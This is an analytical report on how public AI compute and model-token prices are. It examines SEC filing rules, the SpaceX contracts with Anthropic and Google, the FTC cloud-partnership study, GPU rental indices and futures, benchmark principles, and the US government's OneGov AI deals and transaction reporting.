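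If Anthropic disclosed that it spent $1 billion on compute to train a particular model, outsiders would know the total cost but not the price per chip-hour. The total could mean 500 million chip-hours at $2 or 250 million at $4. Anthropic's compute pool includes Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, some under ten-year contracts and some rented at short notice at higher rates, and outsiders don't know which chips trained which model. To break down the total, they would need the number of hours on each type of chip and the rate for each.

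The filing also gives Anthropic's revenue for each dollar of compute, which rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This ratio isn't a measure of price, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that compute got cheaper. Anthropic had bought capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, and it earned far more from that capacity when demand surged.

### What companies may leave out of filed contracts

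A prospectus describes a contract in a paragraph or two. A company that has to file the contract itself attaches it as an exhibit under Item 601(b)(10) of the SEC's Regulation S-K.

Under the rule, a company can keep a price private in two ways. First, it generally doesn't have to file a contract made in the ordinary course of business, unless (among other exceptions) its business substantially depends on that contract. Second, when it does have to file, it can redact terms that are not material to investors and that it treats as private or confidential. Since 2019 it has not needed the SEC's permission beforehand. It marks the redacted contract in the list of exhibits, puts a notice on the first page and uses brackets to show where it removed text. SEC staff can ask for the full version and challenge the redactions.

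"Material" here means important to a reasonable investor, which is a poor test for a price register. Anthropic's investors need to know about a $110 billion obligation, but Anthropic could argue that they don't need the hourly rate for each chip, and it might well be right. The rule would then allow it to remove the rate, which is the number other buyers of compute want.

Companies routinely leave blanks in early versions of a filing and fill them in before the sale. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* described the total missing from Anthropic's October filing as "redacted", but Anthropic had left it blank and later filled it in. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the document, found several other important figures blank. Redactions under Item 601, by contrast, are lasting and apply to the attached contracts. Coverage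 of the filing doesn't establish which compute contracts Anthropic attached or which terms it removed, so the list of exhibits is the place to check.

The SEC can press a company to disclose more, as the case of SpaceX shows, which went public five months before Anthropic. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter series on the company's filings, follows SpaceX's contract to rent computing capacity to Anthropic. On 29 May 2026 SEC staff cited Item 601(b)(10) and asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing the contract. Cape Fear Advisors argues, it seems rightly, that SpaceX could hardly call the contract ordinary, since it was worth about $15 billion a year to a company with $18.7 billion of revenue in 2025.

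The same letter lists the contract's monthly price among the changes SpaceX made in response to an earlier question from the staff. The SEC's questions may have helped make the price public, although SpaceX might have disclosed it anyway.

Letters between the SEC and a company about its registration stay confidential for at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026, *Post-mortem*). The SEC released the SpaceX letters 31 days after the company's shares began trading. Any letters about Anthropic's contracts can't appear before about mid-December 2026.

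### What the sellers' filings add

In early May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. It gave the capacity, more than 300 megawatts, but not the price. The price became public two weeks later, when SpaceX published its prospectus. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and a second site.

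In June SpaceX disclosed a second contract, this time giving both price and quantity. Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic's original contract covers roughly 325,000 GPUs. The two contracts can be compared by price per GPU-hour, which is the monthly payment divided by the number of GPUs and by about 730 hours.

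| Customer | Monthly fee | GPUs | Fee per GPU per month | Fee per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $920 million | About 110,000 | About $8,360 | About $11.50 |
| Anthropic (terms of May 2026) | $1.25 billion | About 325,000 | About $3,850 | About $5.30 |

Google appears to pay SpaceX more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic does. The gap could reflect price discrimination, but differences between the deals might also explain it. Google may be renting newer chips. Its fee also covers processors, memory and other components, and Anthropic's may cover a different mix. Google signed a month later, in a tight market. SpaceX also charged both customers a reduced fee while it was bringing the capacity online, and didn't disclose the size of the reduction.

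Google's relationship with SpaceX also makes the comparison harder. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Google is a SpaceX shareholder and that one of its executives has sat on SpaceX's board since 2015. The FTC found that sellers favoured companies they had invested in, but that pattern doesn't predict what a seller will charge its own shareholder. SpaceX disclosed the price, the cancellation terms, the shareholding and the board seat in different places, so a reader had to find and combine them.

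The rough price for Anthropic didn't stay useful for long. By October the two companies had amended their agreements, and the expected monthly fee had risen to $3.1 billion. Published accounts of the new terms don't include the number of GPUs, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is renting about two and a half times as many chips at the old price or fewer than that at a higher price.

SpaceX's later accounts contain even less detail. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that an unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. US accounting rules require companies to disclose when a customer provides more than a tenth of their revenue, but not to name the customer.

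Most other suppliers disclose less about their prices than SpaceX does. In its 2025 prospectus, the neocloud CoreWeave disclosed that OpenAI had committed to pay it up to $11.9 billion through October 2030, which gives a maximum and an end date but no unit price. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025) puts Oracle's contract with OpenAI at $300 billion over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, but the number of chip-hours is unknown, as it is for Anthropic's contract with Amazon. Oracle's accounts don't help much, since they report its contracted revenue as a total across customers.

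Companies sometimes disclose how much compute they are buying but not the exact price. In October 2025 Google and Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's chips and well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026, but Anthropic described its value only as "tens of billions of dollars". That could mean $20 billion or $90 billion, so any price per chip calculated from it could be wrong by a factor of more than four.

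### What the FTC learned by compulsory order

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers from companies without accusing them of breaking the law. The companies had to provide their agreements, along with documents explaining the reasons for the deals and their effects on competition.

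The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that some developers got larger discounts than others. The partnerships required developers to spend a large part of the money they received from a cloud company on that company's services, which FTC staff call "circular spending". They also gave the cloud companies equity in the developers and certain rights to part of their revenue. A developer that pays part of its revenue to its cloud provider may be paying more for compute than its bill shows.

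FTC staff had the contracts but didn't publish the prices in them. They combined or anonymised information where necessary to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, as the FTC Act requires. Their summary of the findings mentions the discounts but doesn't give their size or name the developers that received them. Even the investment totals they list for each partnership ($13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google) come from press reports and the companies' own statements. The UK's CMA also protected company data in its cloud inquiry, for example by publishing market shares as ranges.

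For someone designing a register, the study is good evidence that an agency can obtain these contracts and describe their structure without revealing anyone's price, but much weaker evidence of how common discounts are or how much harm they do. The FTC chose the three partnerships because they were the largest, and its staff warned that the findings might not apply to others. They also said the report was neither a formal economic analysis nor a judgement on whether anyone had broken the law. The law firm Troutman's review, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), describes the report's significance as uncertain since the change of US administration.

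The study was also slow for a fast-moving market. The FTC issued its orders in January 2024, the companies supplied information until September, and the report came out in January 2025. Anthropic made its current minimum commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and signed its contracts with SpaceX, after the report was published. The FTC would have to issue new orders to learn the discounts in those agreements.

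## Price indices and futures for rented AI chips

Several companies are trying to make compute prices public without waiting for a law. Start-ups publish indices that combine many rental prices for a type of chip into a single figure, and exchanges plan to list futures contracts based on these indices. Buyers who could look up a reliable market price daily would have less need for a public register of prices.

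Hindustan Times' *How to turn compute into a financial asset* describes an earlier, failed attempt at an open market for computing power. The Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange opened in 2014 so that firms could buy and sell spare capacity, and closed in 2016. Its founders had hoped that futures would follow. According to its chief executive, Randolf Roth, standardising the general-purpose processors of the time proved too difficult, and connecting different companies' clouds cost too much.

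The new ventures' futures will settle in cash, so nobody has to connect one cloud to another. But the ventures still have to decide when one hour of computing counts as the same product as another.

### How an index is built

The clearest recipe is in CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft that the London company's oversight body had not yet approved. The index covers the on-demand price of one Nvidia H100, an older chip that AI companies still use heavily. Every hour, CF Benchmarks would calculate it as follows:

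1. Collect asking prices from a panel of 15 rental services, which excludes the hyperscalers.
2. Convert each quote to a price for one chip for one hour, so that an eight-chip server at $24 an hour counts as $3. Remove duplicates and any quote more than 24 hours old.
3. Average each provider's quotes, and drop any provider whose average has moved by more than 33% since the last figure the index accepted from it.
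4. Drop any remaining provider whose average is more than 60% above or below the median provider's.
5. Average all the quotes that are left, after cutting the weight of any provider with more than 25% of them down to 25%. If fewer than five providers remain, repeat the previous figure.

The weight cap can change the index a lot. If one provider has 60 quotes at $2 and four others have 10 quotes each at $3, the plain average is $2.40. The cap reduces the large provider's weight from 60% to 25%, which raises the index to $2.75.

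These rules avoid differences in chip and contract length by including only on-demand rentals of one version of the H100. They do not adjust for location, so quotes from different regions go into the same average. Each quote counts equally, however many chips the provider rents at that price, so a quote that no customer accepts can move the index as much as one at which a provider rents out a whole data centre.

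The outlier rules can also delay a genuine price rise. If chips become scarce and several providers raise their price from $3 to $4.20 within an hour, the index drops those providers because the jump is 40%. It readmits them only once their prices are within 30% of the median of the remaining providers, so it shows the old price until the others catch up. If too few providers remain, the index repeats its last figure.

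### Asking prices and prices paid

Exchanges have chosen indices from two start-ups, Silicon Data and Ornn. Silicon Data combines quoted prices with transactions, while Ornn uses only transactions. According to the Hindustan Times, Ornn's index is noisier than Silicon Data's but harder to manipulate, since a seller can change an asking price alone but needs a buyer to create a transaction.

Other firms have tried to cover more of the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes indices that a research firm builds by surveying neoclouds and buyers about rentals of every length, from on-demand to five years. One of them tracks the price of one-year H100 contracts, which is closer to what a large buyer negotiates than any on-demand price. But the indices depend on respondents reporting their own deals accurately.

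| Index | What goes in | Rental terms |
|---|---|---|
| CF Benchmarks (draft) | Asking prices | On-demand |
| Silicon Data, as used by CME | Asking prices and transactions | On-demand |
| Ornn | Transactions | Spot |
| SemiAnalysis | Survey answers from buyers and sellers | On-demand to five years |

In China, where many kinds of chip compete, Shanghai Metals Market combines rental prices for five chips into one index. It converts each chip, including Huawei's Ascend 910B and a gaming graphics card, into the equivalent of an H100 on standard terms (*Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"*, 2026). The company's chief computing analyst complained of opaque transaction prices and quotes made on inconsistent terms (Yicai Global, *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index*, 2026). A composite lets buyers compare different chips, but the comparison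 depends on the conversion rates. If a chip does half as much work as an H100 on one task and a quarter as much on another, no single rate is right for both.

### Why published prices disagree

In mid-2026, published prices for an hour on an H100 ranged from $0.94 to $7.40, a nearly eightfold difference. The choice between asking prices and prices paid explains only a little of this. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October, a gap of 29%. (The advertised figure was preliminary and came from only 36 listings.)

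Timing also explains some of the difference between trackers. Semafor reported, using Ornn's data, that the H100's rental price had risen 63% in a month. At that rate, a tracker a month out of date would have shown a price about 39% too low.

Together, a 29% gap and a 63% rise would turn a price of $3 into about $6.30, little more than double. Most of the eightfold range therefore probably comes from trackers that price different products under the same name. An hour on a chip that the owner can reclaim at any moment isn't worth the same as an hour with guaranteed service from a hyperscaler. The way a provider connects its chips also affects what an hour is worth, because a training run may need thousands of chips to work together.

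The gap between the two leading indices has varied widely. According to the Hindustan Times, Silicon Data's H100 price was 40% above Ornn's in the spring of 2026 but about 10% above two months later. A buyer whose contract was tied to an index could have paid very different amounts depending on which index the contract named.

### The contracts that indices miss

Semafor reports that neither Silicon Data nor Ornn can see the private contracts of the biggest companies, so their indices rely on spot prices from smaller neoclouds, and these prices tend to be more volatile. Neoclouds are a practical choice because many post hourly prices on simple terms. A hyperscaler's price for a large customer may depend on a ten-year commitment, an investment and discounts on unrelated services, and there is no obvious way to include such terms in an hourly average.

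The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gives the US derivatives regulator's preliminary view that private, bilateral agreements account for most of the economic value in compute. If so, an index of on-demand neocloud prices covers only the smaller, publicly visible part of the market.

Buyers can't reliably estimate contract prices by subtracting a normal long-commitment discount from an on-demand index, because the discount changes. Silicon Data (2026) found in April that long contracts were not meaningfully cheaper than on-demand rental, and that some cost more, because buyers were paying to be sure of getting chips. The usual discount may return when chips become plentiful again, but someone who sees only the on-demand price can't tell when that happens or how large the discount is.

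Hyperscalers are best placed to fill the gap, but they may not want to. Semafor quotes Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, as saying that they "benefit from opaque pricing and kind of bundled pricing". Wilson has an interest in the matter because DRW backs Silicon Data, but the argument is sound, since hyperscalers know far more about prices than the customers they bargain with.

### How a buyer would use the futures

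A futures contract lets two parties agree now on a price for a later date. CME Group (2026), one of the largest operators of derivatives exchanges, announced in May that it would offer futures on Silicon Data's indices. One contract would track rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip and the other would track those for the newer B200. CME Group's *Compute Futures* lists the size of each contract as 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, and buyers can trade up to 36 months ahead. A one-cent change in the hourly price changes the value of a contract by $7.30.

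Suppose a start-up expects to rent 100 H100s on demand for all of next June. It buys 100 June contracts at $3.10 an hour, covering 73,000 GPU-hours. If the index settles at $4, the start-up gains 90 cents on each hour, or $65,700. It pays its cloud provider $292,000 for the chips, so its net cost is $226,300, or $3.10 an hour. If the index settles at $2.50, the chips cost $182,500 and the start-up loses $43,800 on the futures, so its net cost is still $226,300.

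The hedge works perfectly only if the start-up's own price matches the index. If its provider charges $4.60 when the index is at $4, the start-up pays a net $3.70 an hour despite the hedge. Traders call the risk of such a mismatch basis risk. *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) gives the example of a company that rents Nvidia H200 chips in one region but hedges with an H100 or B200 index built from prices in several regions.

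The futures also pay out money rather than computing time. A start-up that can't find 100 chips in June will have $65,700 but won't be able to train its model. Buyers who sign long contracts mainly to secure supply, which is part of Anthropic's reason for signing them, worry less about price, the only risk the futures cover.

Futures prices could indicate what traders expect AI chips to rent for in later years, which no on-demand index can do. Traders can store oil and sell it later, which ties its future price to today's, but they can't store an unused GPU-hour. The price of a 2028 contract would therefore mostly reflect expected rental prices that year, plus a premium for bearing risk. A developer negotiating a three-year deal could usefully compare the seller's offer with 36 months of public futures prices, even though none of those prices came from a three-year deal.

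That benefit depends on enough companies trading. Semafor argues that without commercial users the market would be gambling, and notes that CoreWeave, whose founders used to run energy hedge funds, has no busy compute-trading desk. Some in the industry told the Hindustan Times that a well-functioning market could be a decade away. The index companies reply that no commodity market began with perfectly standard goods. The oil market supports their argument. Refiners and airlines can still use oil futures even though, in March 2026, some Middle Eastern oil futures rose above $150 a barrel while the main American benchmark stayed below $100.

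### Why trading has not begun

CME Group (2026) set a launch date of 5 October, subject to regulatory review, but missed it. The CFTC published its request for comment on 21 August and gave the public until 20 October to respond, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026). Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval in time.

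CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). On 23 October he still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). By the end of that month the CFTC had received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). No approval appears to have followed by early December, so CME's contracts have no trading volume to judge.

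Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced in May 2026 that it would launch cash-settled futures on Ornn's index, subject to regulatory approval (ICE, 2026). In August, however, Chmiel reported that ICE's planned contract would use the NATIVX COIL index, which measures computing and connectivity after adjusting for energy use. It is unclear whether this contract replaced the Ornn one or is a separate product, and neither appears to have started trading. Smaller venues moved sooner, including an exchange in Bermuda run by the software firm Architect.

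The CFTC has good reasons for caution. Under US law an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and a provider whose asking price feeds an index might also trade the futures. Under CF Benchmarks' draft rules, a provider with a quarter of the index's weight could raise its posted price from $3 to $3.90, a 30% increase that just passes the outlier test. If every other price stayed at $3, the index would rise by 22.5 cents. On 10,000 contracts of CME's size, the provider would gain about $1.6 million if they settled at that moment, though it would lose some on-demand customers for an hour or two. Settling against an average over many days would make such manipulation harder, and basing the index on transaction prices would make it harder still.

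The CFTC also asked whether it should allow a contract to settle against data that it can't observe, verify or monitor. It raised the possibility of requiring exchanges to set up information-sharing arrangements with every compute provider whose prices enter the index. These arrangements would give exchanges some of the records that a price register needs, but wouldn't make them public.

### The international principles for benchmarks

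The usual standard for such indices is the *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of national market regulators. IOSCO published them in 2013, after banks had manipulated LIBOR, an interest rate that set payments on trillions of dollars of loans and contracts. The 19 principles cover governance, the quality of the data and method, and accountability. They are not binding, but some countries have put similar rules into law.

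The principles call for a benchmark to rest on prices formed by competition and anchored in observable arm's-length transactions, meaning those between parties with no special relationship. The benchmark doesn't have to use transactions alone every day, but the company that calculates it must say which kinds of data take priority and when it uses judgement instead. The company should also publish its method, explain changes to it and keep records that an auditor can check.

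The arm's-length test may exclude Amazon's sales of compute to Anthropic, because Amazon is also a shareholder in Anthropic, even though those prices would be among the most informative in the market. Leaving such deals out keeps prices that may be influenced by shared ownership out of the index, but it also makes the index less representative.

Under the principles, the company should identify, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, for example by keeping the staff who calculate the benchmark away from anyone who would profit from its level. Silicon Data has an obvious conflict because DRW is a trading firm that could buy and sell futures on the index. This doesn't mean either company has done anything wrong, but it gives users reason to ask who can see the data before publication and who can overrule the formula.

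Independent oversight is the other main safeguard. CME Group's *Petroleum Index Benchmark Statement* (2025) describes two committees that review whether its oil benchmarks are accurate, reliable and representative, and can challenge the staff who run them. A price register that published averages would need the same protections, because companies would soon write those averages into contracts and so have a reason to distort them.

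### Indices of token prices

Model access also has price indices. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* combines the prices of more than 300 models, weighted by how much customers use each one. It stood at 65 cents per million tokens on 21 November 2026, down from 79 cents a week earlier.

A fall like that can happen without any model becoming cheaper. Suppose customers can choose between a frontier model at $5 per million tokens and a small one at 25 cents. If the frontier model handles 10% of tokens, the average price is about 73 cents. If its share drops to 8%, the average falls to 63 cents, even though neither price has changed. The index is therefore a reasonable measure of the average price of a token, but a poor guide to whether a particular customer is getting a good deal.

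It also relies on posted or reference prices, and it gets its usage data from services that route requests to many developers' models. If a bank negotiates directly with Anthropic and sends its requests straight to Claude, the data can omit both the price it pays and its usage.

### Whether an index can replace a register

Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said in CME's August announcement that two companies buying identical capacity could pay "wildly different prices" without knowing who got the better deal, and that they would now have a benchmark for comparison. This is largely true for a start-up renting a few dozen H100s by the hour, which can compare its quote with the index and complain or leave if it is paying 50% more.

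For larger contracts, an index is mostly useful for testing possible explanations of price differences. SpaceX appears to charge Google about 2.2 times as much per GPU-hour as it originally charged Anthropic. In late November, Silicon Data's indices put the B200 at $6.94 and the H100 at $3.10, also a ratio of 2.2. If Google is renting mainly newer chips and Anthropic mainly older ones, that alone could explain the gap. But the indices don't show which chips either company is renting, which an investigator would need to know to check for favouritism.

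Because an index averages prices across buyers, readers also cannot use it to check what a particular government department paid, or whether a hyperscaler gives better prices to developers it has invested in.

Indices are faster than a register, already exist, and need no legislation. But they depend on sellers continuing to post prices or share transactions voluntarily. The CFTC asked whether futures would change sellers' willingness to do so. They might well, because a hyperscaler that profits from opaque prices has little reason to help build a benchmark that its customers can cite in negotiations. A legal duty to report transactions would remove that choice, and index companies could use the reported contract prices if the register released them in a usable form.

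## What governments disclose about the prices they pay

A government can make publication of the price a condition of buying from a hyperscaler, which can refuse to share its prices with an index company. The US federal government publishes the headline terms of its AI deals and requires contractors to report individual sales to a private database, but outsiders have so far learned little from either.

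### From one dollar to half price

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from. In April 2025 it launched OneGov, a programme to bargain with technology companies on behalf of the whole government, because agencies had been paying different prices for the same software. That August GSA announced that any federal agency could get a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. It soon had similar offers for Anthropic's Claude at $1 and Google's Gemini at $0.47. According to Bell, in *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*, a rival AI company called Ask Sage filed a formal protest against the $1 deals on 15 August. A competitor would have struggled to object if the discounts had been private.

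GSA has published ChatGPT's $1 price with two different units. It announced the price as $1 per agency, but in May 2026 its ordering portal, *OneGov IT*, listed it as $1 per user. A department with 50,000 employees would pay $1 under the first and $50,000 under the second. Both are nearly free, so the confusion did little harm, but if the price were $20, the difference would be about $1 million.

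The first offers ran out in the autumn of 2026. From 1 October OpenAI replaced its $1 offer with a 50% discount on tokens, with no minimum spend. It also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports. Anthropic extended its own $1 offer by a month and then, on 27 October, switched to a 40% discount. Google extended its $0.47 offer twice. By 25 November GSA's *Buy SI* listed these terms ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI):

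| Product | Published price | Until | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
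| xAI, Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

OneGov also covers compute. Besides Amazon's offer of up to $1 billion, the portal in May 2026 listed 20% discounts on Google's own cloud services and on Microsoft's, but none of these is a price per GPU-hour.

### Why a percentage is not a price

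When GSA announced the OpenAI deal, it promised "stable, discounted pricing" for more than two years, but its published terms guarantee only a stable discount. For example, if a model's list price is $10 per million tokens, an agency with a 50% discount pays $5. If the developer raises the list price to $14, the agency pays $7, which is 40% more, at the same discount.

GSA's announcement also doesn't define the list price. It could be the price on the day of signing, the current price on OpenAI's website, or a separate price for the versions that meet federal security rules. Agencies can also buy through resellers and cloud marketplaces, which may have their own price lists. Because the deal runs to the end of 2028, agencies will probably spend much of their money on models that OpenAI hasn't released yet, at list prices it hasn't set. The contract may settle these questions, but the public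 terms don't show whether it does.

A percentage discount off the current list price can help agencies when that price falls. If the list price drops from $10 to $6, a 50% discount lowers what agencies pay from $5 to $3, while a fixed price of $5 would leave them paying almost as much as everyone else. GSA could protect agencies whether the list price rises or falls by asking for 50% off the current list price or $5, whichever is lower, and it could publish both numbers.

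A bigger discount does not always give a lower price. A 50% discount on a $10 model brings it to $5, but a 40% discount on an $8 model brings it to $4.80.

An agency that knows its price per token may still be unable to predict its bill. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* cites the analyst firm Gartner's warning that costs are hard to predict because sellers aren't open about how they calculate and bill tokens. Forrester, another analyst firm, adds that a few heavy users can account for a large share of the cost.

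Most of these gaps would be easy to close. GSA could add to its table each model's dollar price per million tokens and the date each price applied.

### What happens when a promotion ends

Moving from a nominal fee to a token price can greatly increase a department's spending. If 10,000 employees each use 2 million tokens a month, their department uses 20 billion. At $5 per million tokens, it would pay $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. Under the old offer, it would have paid at most $10,000.

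Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, warned about this in a March 2026 law comment. She compares the promotional offers to loss leaders, products a shop sells cheaply to bring in customers. Federal procurement rules discourage a version of the practice called buying-in, in which a seller bids below cost and expects to recover its losses later, for example through overpriced follow-on contracts.

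FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* quotes her prediction that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." She argues that switching becomes hard even without a technical barrier. Employees store projects in one assistant and build it into their routines, while the agency loses some of its ability to do the work another way. By the time the promotion ends, leaving would disrupt months of work, and the seller knows it.

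Tillipman used resellers' published prices to show that prices can rise substantially after a promotion, and she found that most renewal terms weren't public. FedScoop found similar gaps in the renewal terms in August 2026, about a month before three of the offers were due to end. The reseller Carahsoft wrote on its Gemini page that customers "must renew at a per user price" but didn't give the price. For ChatGPT it mentioned tiers based on the number of users, and for Claude it gave only the end date.

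She proposes that sellers commit in advance to a price for the period after the promotion, and that agencies limit their pilots and track how dependent they are becoming. She would also make uniform public disclosure of the terms, over the whole life of an agreement, a condition of taking part in OneGov. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to publish terms in August 2025 such as $1 for the first year, then half of a stated list price, with no minimum spend. An agency could then have estimated its second-year bill before thousands of its employees came to rely on the product. Sellers would reasonably object that nobody can set an exact AI price a year ahead, but they could more easily commit to a maximum price.

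Events in the autumn support part of her case, because agencies got very little notice. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* dates Anthropic's new terms to 27 October, four days before the old offer was due to end. Agencies got even less notice about Gemini. Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that Google's offer expired on a Sunday and GSA posted the extension on its website the following Tuesday.

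But agencies can cut their use or leave at any time under the OpenAI and Anthropic renewals, because neither company requires a minimum spend. The renewal price is also half of list price, not the inflated follow-on price that the buying-in rules are meant to prevent. Agencies that depended less on the products might have won bigger discounts, but the published terms don't show whether they would have.

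Some sellers also want more disclosure. Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026) describes a white paper from the Center for Procurement Advocacy, whose members include Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The center asks the administration to publish a single inventory of discounted software offers, with their expiry dates, expected price increases and participating agencies. GSA's November table gives the expiry dates but not the price increases or the agencies. GSA keeps a more detailed discount sheet, but only government users can log in to see it.

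### The agency's case

GSA didn't present the $1 offers as permanent. Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long procurement, and paying by use was the next step. An agency that has tried several assistants for a year knows which ones its staff use and roughly how many tokens they need, so it is better prepared to negotiate than one relying on a sales presentation.

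In FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that some agencies had used the published offers to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA. She also said that prices would "eventually increase". In the same article, a NASA procurement official credits OneGov with helping his agency establish that the tools were worth having. A single negotiation also saves work. In FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, the chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare asked whether anyone would prefer 50 agencies to negotiate separately for similar services.

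The savings figures are weaker evidence. In September 2026 GSA credited OneGov with about $1.68 billion in savings. About $1.4 billion of that came from AI deals that had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, which works out to about $400 per employee. GSA didn't explain what it compared the prices with, and the choice of comparison can greatly change the result. Suppose an agency gets licences with a list price of $400 for all 10,000 of its employees at almost no cost, but would otherwise have bought only 2,000. It saved about $4 million compared with the list price, but only about $800,000 compared with what it would have spent.

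### A private record of public purchases

The US government runs something close to a price register, called Transactional Data Reporting. GSA (2016) created it so that federal buyers could compare a quote with what other agencies had paid. Contractors report monthly on their sales under certain GSA contracts, and the National Law Review lists the price paid per unit among the required details.

In return, GSA dropped two duties for contractors that report transactions. Under the older rules, they had to disclose their commercial pricing when they negotiated a contract. They also had to monitor what they charged a chosen customer or group of customers, because a price cut there could oblige them to cut the government's price as well. GSA's officers can still ask for more information when they can't judge whether a price is fair, but they no longer get it routinely. For AI, this means the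 government knows more about what its own agencies pay for Claude but less about what commercial customers such as banks pay.

Only authorised users can see the data. GSA planned to give access first to the managers who oversee categories of spending, then to its own contracting officers, and then to the agencies placing orders. It also promised a public extract of the data it could release under the Freedom of Information Act, and asked for views on the extract in *Seeking Input on the Public Release of Data* (2016). It is unclear whether GSA published the extract.

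The system began as a pilot covering about 30% of the contracts on GSA's main purchasing schedule, the set of pre-negotiated contracts through which agencies also buy the OneGov AI products. In June 2025 GSA announced it would add 62 categories of products and cloud services, and then made reporting mandatory across the schedule. It announced full implementation in January 2026, but in April GSA's *Digital Grocery Cart* (2026) still referred to future savings "once TDR is fully implemented". Sellers of AI products should therefore be reporting what agencies pay for them.

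### What the auditors found

GSA's inspector general has criticised the system repeatedly since the pilot began. The latest review, *FAS is Expanding the Transactional Data Reporting Rule* (Goco, 2025), found that auditors could not use 87% of reported sales from the 2022 financial year for price analysis, because the reports didn't match products and services on GSA's contracts. The unusable share fell to 65% in 2024 but was 73% in the first eight months of the 2025 financial year.

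Services had by far the worst match rate. Contractors reported more than $4.9 billion of services sales in 2025, and 98% of that amount couldn't be matched to anything on a contract. GSA's software flags entries that don't match, but contractors don't have to correct them.

Records of AI sales could easily be just as vague. If a reseller reports "Claude usage, one month, $84,000", nobody can work out the price per token. But AI sales should be much easier to record precisely than consulting work, because a developer sells a limited number of models with exact version names, and its billing system already counts the tokens. A register for AI could reject any entry that lacked a model name and a token count. Large compute contracts would be harder to record, since much of their value can lie in terms that don't appear on an invoice.

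Officials also made little use of the data they had. In an audit published in 2023, none of the 23 contracting officers interviewed had ever used the data to evaluate or negotiate a price. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA’s Fiscal Year 2020 Transactional Data Reporting Pilot Evaluation* reports that GSA could produce only one supposed example of such use in more than six years. In that case, the contractor had called its own data unreliable, and the officer didn't rely on it.

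GSA has since fed the data into an automated pricing tool for products, but Goco found that the tool uses only the median price from very small orders, of about five units or fewer, which is of little use to a buyer of 50,000 licences. The tool also mainly compares prices with those in other government contracts, so an inflated price would pass if every agency were paying it.

GSA is more positive, reporting that the first stage of mandatory reporting avoided $20.2 million a year in costs and that it expects the full system to save $50 million a year. The burden on contractors is larger, which GSA estimated in a Federal Register notice (2025) at about $122 million in the first year, when many contractors must set up new systems, and $70 million a year after that. But reporting replaces older disclosures, which GSA estimated in 2016 would cost contractors about $102 million a year across the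 whole schedule. The new system may therefore cost contractors less than the old one, even if it costs them more than it saves the government.

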